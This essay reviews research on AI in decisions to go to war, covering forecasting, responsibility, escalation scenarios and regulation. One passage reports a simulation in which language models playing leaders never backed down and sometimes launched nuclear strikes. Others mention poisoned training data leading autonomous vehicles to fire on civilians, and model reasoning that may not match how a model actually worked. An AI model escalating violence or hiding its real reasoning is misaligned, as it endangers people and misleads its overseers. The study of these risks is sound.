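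That figure is hard to interpret without knowing what it is a percentage of. The illustrative system above is right in 95% of all situations, but a system that never gave an alarm would be right in 99%. If attacks followed seven in ten of Raven Sentry's warnings, its warnings were right much more often than the illustrative system's 15%, but attacks in Afghanistan were frequent, which makes any warning more likely to be right. If attacks followed in 30 of every 100 situations, the same illustrative system's alarms would be right 89% of the time. Success against an insurgency is therefore poor evidence that a similar tool could tell when one state is about to invade another.

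The security consultancy Rhombus Power says its models predicted Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine four months ahead. This example is more relevant to war between states, but a single success means little unless we also know how many invasions such models predicted that never happened.

Neil Renic, a scholar at the University of New South Wales in Canberra, raises a related doubt about using AI to judge a war's prospect of success or, in the ethics of force short of war, the probability of escalation. He thinks optimism about AI's ability to calculate these probabilities is largely misplaced, because war will always be uncertain and no system can escape the limits of foresight.

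### Forecasters that state their doubts

Erskine's description fits a system that gives an alarm or a recommendation better than it fits a good forecaster. A forecaster is calibrated if the events it rates at 15% happen about 15% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. A calibrated version of the system above would report "15%" instead of sounding an alarm, so everyone in the room would see the uncertainty.

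AI systems can now forecast about as well as skilled people. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Ben Wilson, December 2026) reports a statistical tie between ten professional forecasters and the ten best AI systems on questions that the forecasting platform Metaculus set between May and August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, compared with 20 points in spring 2025. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines, according to *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (AFP, October 2026).

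These results weaken the case for predicted permissibility. Erskine wants leaders to understand that AI outputs are "data-driven guesses", but professional forecasters also guess. A government that preferred its own staff's guesses would need to show that they were better. False certainty can come from how a system or an official presents a forecast, and is not inherent in AI forecasting. For example, a 60% chance might become "likely" in one memo and "expected" in the next.

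Parity does not remove the risk, though. A good average over many questions is weak evidence of accuracy on the few that concern an imminent war, when an adversary may also be feeding the system false signs. Once a war has begun, nobody can check whether another month of talks would have succeeded, whereas contest organisers can later check the answers to their questions. A government also cannot learn from a forecast how probable an attack must be before striking first is permissible. That is a moral and legal question, and a precise number makes it easier to overlook.

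### When nobody could foresee the error

Erskine holds that leaders and states remain fully responsible for their decisions when they rely on AI advice. The advice may even add to their responsibility, since a government that can foresee more should have more to answer for, just as a president has more to answer for than a private citizen. Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, likewise holds responsible the humans who decide when and how to use force.

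Others think AI creates a responsibility gap. We normally blame people only for what they could foresee and control. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines disrupt this practice, because neither the maker nor the user can predict what such a machine will do. If nobody could foresee that a system would wrongly report an attack, blaming the minister who believed it looks like blaming someone for bad luck. We cannot blame the machine either, because it lacks reflexive autonomy.

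This objection has limited force against decision support. The minister could not foresee this particular false report, but could foresee that the system would produce some, and chose to go to war based on one. Ministers cannot directly inspect an intelligence chief's thinking either, and we still blame them if they never asked how good the evidence was.

In automated self-defence, nobody makes that choice at the time. Two states' systems might react to each other in ways no tester anticipated. One would then have to look for responsibility in the decision to deploy them. Erskine's view that states are agents helps here, because the state still exists after the officials who bought the system have retired. In a brief for Erskine's report, the law professor Ashley Deeks concludes that using force because of an AI error would probably be an internationally wrongful act, unless the state had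 made an honest and objectively reasonable mistake or had some other recognised defence.

The exception for reasonable mistakes is a problem for the claim that responsibility is never diminished. Suppose a state tested its system thoroughly and sought independent confirmation, but an enemy had corrupted the data in a way no reasonable check would reveal. The state might owe compensation, but it is hard to say that anyone deserves blame. Erskine can accept that some disasters have no culprit, because her argument requires only that no responsibility passes to the machine.

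The claim that responsibility grows with AI also needs to be qualified, because Erskine ties duties to the ability to fulfil them. When a system predicts outcomes that its users could not foresee, and they cannot check its predictions, they gain foresight but lose some control. They then have a stronger duty to test the system before relying on it, but they are not more to blame for errors they could not have detected.

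Mitja Sienknecht of European University Viadrina, who took part in Erskine's project, offers another answer. Under what Sienknecht calls "proxy responsibility", one actor takes responsibility for the decisions of another actor or a machine that cannot bear it, much as parents pay for a window their child has broken. A state could name an office or oversight body in advance to answer for what its AI systems produce, which would give that body a reason to test them before a crisis. But answering for an error is different from being at fault for it, and a body with no power to switch the system off would be only a scapegoat. It could even give leaders a human buffer in addition to the AI.

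### Erskine's four remedies

Erskine first recommends educating political and military leaders about how these systems work and where they fail. The cadets' results are encouraging, although they cannot prove that training was the cause. Horowitz and Kahn found automation bias among people who knew a little about AI, so a short briefing might make a wary minister overconfident. Erskine wants leaders to learn that the systems lack understanding and judgement, but leaders would probably gain more from working through the table of alarms above.

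Governments should also state explicitly that responsibility for going to war remains with political and military leaders and with the relevant executive and legislative bodies. This would take little effort and would make "the system advised it" a weaker excuse afterwards. Researchers could test whether it would also change how leaders feel when they decide.

Her third proposal is that developers should design systems without human traits, with warnings about their limitations, and with cues reminding users that the decision is theirs. This is easier for a program that displays a probability than for one that converses fluently. Explanations may help, as they did in the Israeli study, but Kahn and colleagues caution that simplistic or mentally demanding ones can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

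Finally, Erskine wants states to adopt "supplementary responsibilities of restraint", new norms on whether, when and how to use AI in judgements about starting a war. She leaves their content open. One norm might require a government that cites a forecast to justify striking first to tell its legislature how often the system gives false alarms. Another might require confirmation from evidence that the system did not use. In the illustration above, a second alarm from an equally accurate and fully independent system would raise the chance of an attack from 15% to about 77%, but a second alarm from a system trained on the same data might hardly raise it.

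Such norms should not treat abstaining from AI as automatically safe. Filler argues that a commander who rejects a more precise AI-enabled option to stay morally safe is not innocent of the avoidable harm that follows. The same would be true of a government that went to war after refusing to consult a well-tested system that would have indicated no attack was coming.

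## What the research project found about AI and the decision to go to war

Erskine developed her warnings about AI advice within a larger project, "Anticipating the Future of War", which ran from 2022 to 2025. Some of its 22 researchers are more hopeful about AI than she is. Erskine and Steven Miller held workshops in Canberra in June 2023 and July 2024. The researchers discussed their recommendations with senior Australian officials and published their work in special issues of the *Australian Journal of International Affairs* (2024) and *Cambridge Forum on AI: Law and Governance* (2025 to January 2026). Erskine condensed the findings into a policy report in August 2025, and the Australian National University sent a shorter version to the United Nations.

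The project sorts the problems into four "complications". AI may displace human judgement and so escalate conflicts, people may come to depend on it, its opacity may make decisions harder to justify, and it may change the organisations that use it.

### Wars that nobody chose

Ashley Deeks asks when a state would be legally responsible if its machines used force by mistake. Her three scenarios all involve armed, uncrewed underwater vehicles that patrol and can fire in self-defence. In one, two foreign warships are passing lawfully through a state's waters when its vehicles wrongly classify them as an imminent threat and sink them. In another, an enemy has corrupted the vehicles' training data, and the vehicles fire on a cruise ship carrying 1,000 passengers and on a naval centre in a neighbouring country.

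In the remaining scenario, the conflict escalates without any malfunction. State A's vehicles approach State B's and use sonar to collect information about them. State B's vehicles jam the sonar, as they were trained to do. State A's vehicles respond to the jamming with warning shots, and State B's respond to the shots with missiles, which sink State A's vehicles. Each rule looks defensible on its own. Both states had tested their systems, but neither had expected them to meet another uncrewed system.

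Lawyers have not settled whether an honest mistake excuses a state that uses force. After the Vincennes shot down the Iranian airliner in 1988, the United States suggested that such a mistake might be an excuse, and several other governments seemed to agree. Deeks would excuse only reasonable mistakes and sets a demanding standard for machines. Before deploying a system, a careful state would try to hack it and would test it against a second system, its own or an ally's, that plays the adversary. By that standard, both states in the sonar encounter are at fault, because such encounters are now foreseeable.

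The sonar encounter destroys only machines, so both governments would still have time to treat it as an accident. But they might not, as Deeks warns that adversaries may forgive machine error less readily than human error. In the cruise-ship case, she thinks the state whose vehicles fired would need to contact the victim at once and perhaps share technical evidence of what went wrong.

### AI advice in a nuclear crisis

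When AI is used for decision support, a person still makes the choice, and the project's researchers disagree about whether AI would calm that person or add to the danger. In Erskine's report, the international relations scholars Nicholas Wheeler and Marcus Holmes argue that AI could promote "security dilemma sensibility", a leader's openness to the possibility that an adversary is acting out of fear and that the leader's own actions helped to cause it. They apply the idea to the Cuban Missile Crisis and to Able Archer, a 1983 NATO exercise that alarmed some Soviet officials. They think AI might find signs of fear in data where analysts see only aggression. They do not want it to replace face-to-face diplomacy, which builds a kind of trust that analysis cannot.

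Benjamin Zala of Monash University worries more about early warning. Precision conventional missiles, missile defences and anti-satellite weapons already make nuclear deterrence more fragile and signals in a crisis harder to interpret. He would therefore limit what governments do with AI-assisted warnings, and prefers uses such as plotting evasive manoeuvres or verifying arms control agreements. He also wants non-nuclear allies to assess the risks of their own early-warning work.

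These positions differ less in their views of AI than in how much time they assume leaders have to decide. The Cuban missile crisis lasted thirteen days, long enough for advisers to question an analysis of Soviet motives, while a warning of incoming missiles leaves only minutes to respond.

Wheeler and Holmes's hope also depends on AI being inclined to suggest ways to back down. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play opposing leaders in a simulated nuclear crisis. No model ever chose accommodation or withdrawal, even under acute pressure; at most, they reduced the level of violence. Strategic nuclear attacks were rare but occurred, and the taboo against using nuclear weapons did not restrain the models. Threats provoked counter-escalation more often than compliance. When both sides were highly credible, the conflict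 accelerated, although deterrence theory generally predicts that credible threats will prevent conflict.

These results help fill a gap in Erskine's argument, which depends on AI advice favouring war, but they are weak evidence about AI advisers. Payne's models played leaders, whereas a real leader could ask an adviser for the best case for backing down. The simulation also began in a nuclear crisis, so it cannot show how often real disputes would become nuclear, and later models may behave differently. Still, a government that hoped for empathetic advice would have to test for it, because skill at strategy evidently does not guarantee empathy.

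### Whether support sharpens judgement or dulls it

Karina Vold, a philosopher at the University of Toronto, plays devil's advocate for AI support. She claims only that it has some benefits, not that they outweigh its risks. Human judgement is subject to many known biases, and Vold cites interviews with 30 current and former NATO commanders and senior staff officers, which found that they rely heavily on professional judgement, discretion and intuition. AI could help them narrow the options, visualise a situation and compensate for fatigue.

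In *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom*, Renic (2026) fears that help from AI would damage the qualities most needed in a decision about war. He calls for a "tragic sensibility", which combines his doubts about foresight with a wariness of unconstrained ambition. His best example is NATO's intervention in Libya in 2011. A forecasting system would surely have correctly predicted a quick military victory. But officials would have been mistaken to ask only about the fighting, because Libya then disintegrated politically and slave markets later appeared on its coast.

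Renic also cites Vietnam, where American officials relied on counts of enemy dead and underestimated North Vietnam's will to fight. Both failures happened without machine learning, so they are better evidence against narrow thinking than against AI. An official could ask a language model what might go wrong after a victory. Renic would presumably reply that AI makes a narrow measure more tempting by making it look exact, which is plausible and testable. He calls for studies of which interfaces preserve users' agency and which encourage "action bias", the tendency to act when waiting would be better, as goalkeepers do when they dive for a penalty.

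According to Vold, expert intuition grows through deliberate practice in settings where it is safe to fail. A system that narrows the options for commanders takes away some of that practice, which is a difficulty for her case. Armed forces could reduce this problem by having commanders choose a course of action in exercises before they see what the system recommends.

### Accountability without records

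Governments usually use documents to account for their wars. The Truman presidential library, for example, holds more than 500 on the decision to bomb Hiroshima. A machine-learning system produces an output but no record of how it reached it. Language models can now write out their reasoning, but that text may not match the process that produced the answer.

Many proposals aim to make AI more transparent. Sarah Logan of the Australian National University argues that accountability does not require full transparency, because international criminal courts already work without it. Her example is the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, which sat from 1993 to 2017. Its judges were not experts in DNA analysis or satellite imaging, yet they had to decide how much weight to give such evidence.

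The judges used corroboration in the trial of Radislav Krstić, where forensic evidence from mass graves matched survivors' accounts. They also relied on contestation. When the defence in the Popović case called experts to attack the DNA matching, the judges concluded that the challenge had strengthened their confidence in it. They accepted some evidence because they trusted its source, such as American satellite images of disturbed earth, although the United States would not allow any discussion of how it had made them.

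A government could likewise require independent support for a forecast, have competing systems or experts challenge it, and record where the training data came from. The satellite images are the least reassuring precedent, because a government that told its citizens to trust a secret system would be asking for the same deference that the tribunal gave the United States. After the false intelligence about Iraqi weapons in 2003, citizens would have good reason to refuse.

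A court also has years to examine past events and hears from both sides, while a cabinet meets in secret to judge something that has not happened yet, often with nobody speaking for the other view. Logan's methods therefore suit an inquiry after a war better than a decision before one, unless the government gives somebody the job of arguing against the forecast. Yee-Kuang Heng of the University of Tokyo recommends something similar in Erskine's report, a permanent "challenge function" for intelligence analysis that uses AI.

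### "Borgs in the org"

An inquiry does little good unless the state can act on its findings. Erskine and the sociologist Jenny Davis argue that AI could erode this ability, a process they call "Borgs in the org", after the part-machine beings of *Star Trek*. They expect many AI systems to become part of a state's procedures at every level, with one office's output feeding into the next office's work, until officials can no longer choose to leave AI out of a decision.

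Institutional learning is the capacity at risk, meaning the reflection and lasting reform that Erskine expects of a moral agent such as a state. The reform must be structural, so that the organisation behaves differently even if its members' attitudes stay the same. Erskine and Davis consider machine learning different because a system that adjusts its predictions to new data does not reflect on its conduct.

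Erskine and Davis use Britain's Iraq Inquiry as their example. Prime Minister Gordon Brown announced it in 2009, and its chairman, Sir John Chilcot, published the report in 2016. It found that Britain had joined the 2003 invasion before war was a last resort and that Saddam Hussein had posed no imminent threat. In 2017 the government described how it was changing the way advice and information reached decision-makers and the way it reviewed a strategy that was going wrong. The inquiry is a clear case of reflection, but the evidence of lasting reform is weaker because it comes largely from the government itself. Erskine and Davis do not claim that the reforms will prevent another unjustified war.

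Erskine and Davis expect AI to obstruct such learning in four ways. One is that it would disrupt existing deliberative structures, because information would bypass the chains of command on which reviews depend. They accept that this damage may be temporary, since a government can set up new lines of accountability.

Obscured decisions would be harder to repair because investigators would find a system's output on file but might not discover why the system had produced it, and so would not know what to reform. Chilcot's team could at least question the officials who had assessed the intelligence. But if the state preserves the system and its inputs, investigators can remove one piece of evidence, rerun the system and see whether the forecast changes, which they cannot do with a former minister.

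Institutional automation bias could take a weaker or a stronger form. In the weaker form, individual officials defer to AI, and their errors accumulate as analysis moves up the hierarchy. In the stronger form, the organisation builds deference into its procedures, for instance by cutting the time for checking a forecast until nobody checks it. The experiments in which cadets and soldiers distrusted AI do not count against the stronger form, because sceptical officers cannot act on their doubts if the procedure gives them no time.

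Erskine and Davis also predict "magnified" conservatism. Organisations already resist change, and systems that learn from past data would make unprecedented options harder to see. This seems the weakest of the obstacles, because training on old data does not confine a system to old answers, as the Olympiad proofs showed, and conservatism does not always work against restraint. Most international crises have ended without a full-scale war, so a forecast based on them might well favour patience.

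In Erskine's report, Mick Ryan, a former Australian major general now at the Lowy Institute, takes almost the opposite view of learning. He thinks AI could help armed forces adapt faster and carry lessons from small units up to strategists. Ryan has military effectiveness in mind, while Erskine and Davis also want the state to ask whether it should have fought. Both arguments could be right, because a government could get worse at asking that question even as its army got better at learning how to win.

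### How lost learning could weaken norms

Erskine and Davis call the combined effect institutional atrophy, the gradual weakening of a state's capacity to reflect and reform. This matters for war because criticism from other states can lead a state to reform only if that state can examine its own conduct. Erskine and Davis hold that a state cannot internalise a norm without learning, though learning does not guarantee restraint, since a state may reflect and decide that it was right. If many states lost this capacity, norms could decay, because they consist of expectations that states share and keep revising.

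Fear of sanctions or defeat can also make a state obey a norm it has not internalised. Atrophy would leave some of that restraint in place, but only while other states were able and willing to punish or resist violations.

The argument is conceptual, and nobody has tested it. Erskine and Davis offer it as a "provocation" for later research and do not identify a government that has lost the capacity in this way. Researchers could look for early signs by comparing how public agencies responded to serious errors before and after adopting AI.

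Atrophy also creates a puzzle for Erskine's wider theory, which counts states as moral agents partly because they can reflect on their conduct and reform. A state that lost this capacity completely would presumably stop being a moral agent, as a failed state does, and nobody could blame it for its next war. It would be perverse if a government could put its state beyond blame by automating its deliberations.

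A state whose capacity to learn has only partly atrophied is still an agent, because the threshold for agency is modest and a state that learns badly can still learn. If its parliament could order an inquiry but never did, one could blame the state for not using that capacity. If the capacity were lost entirely, one could still blame the state for having let it decay while it was an agent, much as we blame drunk drivers for having chosen to drink. Blame for the war itself would then have to fall on the state's leaders.

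### What regulation leaves out

Erskine and Miller argue that international regulation has a "blind spot", because it concentrates on AI weapons and rarely considers AI in the decision to start a war. For example, a 2023 declaration on military AI, led by the United States and signed by 51 countries, discusses weapons and the law on the conduct of war. American policy has a related gap. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the Pentagon's main directive on autonomy covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons but not systems that analyse intelligence or rank courses of action for commanders.

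Diplomats have begun to look beyond weapons. The "Blueprint for Action" from a summit in Seoul in September 2024, which 61 states supported, lists escalation and a lower threshold for conflict among the risks of military AI and refers to the UN Charter. That December, the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/239, in which it asked for views on military AI, mainly in areas other than autonomous weapons. The Secretary-General's report of June 2025 included a summary of the project's recommendations. "Blind spot" is therefore now slightly too strong for the diplomatic discussion, as Erskine and Miller partly acknowledge, but it is still a fair description of the rules, because the Blueprint is not binding and the resolution set no limits.

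Agreement is firmest on nuclear weapons. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should control decisions to use them. Erskine and Miller doubt that this is enough, because a president might simply endorse AI outputs that nobody can audit. They also think the 18 organisations in the American intelligence community could bring competing AI assessments to a crisis. They treat this as a further problem, but conflicting assessments would at least show a president that the matter was uncertain.

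The Charter already limits when a state may use force, whatever process led to the decision. But the process becomes legally important if the law excuses reasonable mistakes, because governments then need to know how much testing is reasonable. Deeks therefore urges Australia and its closest intelligence allies to consider stating publicly what standard of care they accept.

Technology companies also set limits in the terms on which they supply their models, and several have loosened those limits. OpenAI dropped its ban on "military and warfare" uses in January 2024, though it kept a ban on developing weapons. Google removed its pledge not to build AI for weapons in February 2025. In late 2024, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI agreed to supply models for American defence and national security. Erskine and Miller argue that such companies help create the AI "race" they invoke, partly because fear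 of China helps them resist regulation.

Events in 2026 suggest that AI companies are not always eager military partners. On 26 March a federal judge blocked the Pentagon from branding Anthropic a "supply chain risk". Bechrakis (2026), in *Code of War*, treats the ruling as a sign that private designers now help to shape the conditions under which states use force. Miah Hammond-Errey, another of the project's researchers, similarly warns that states relying on a few American companies for AI could lose some of their autonomy in decisions about war. A company's restrictions may sometimes be wiser than a government's wishes, but voters cannot remove the company, and it can change its terms, as OpenAI and Google did.
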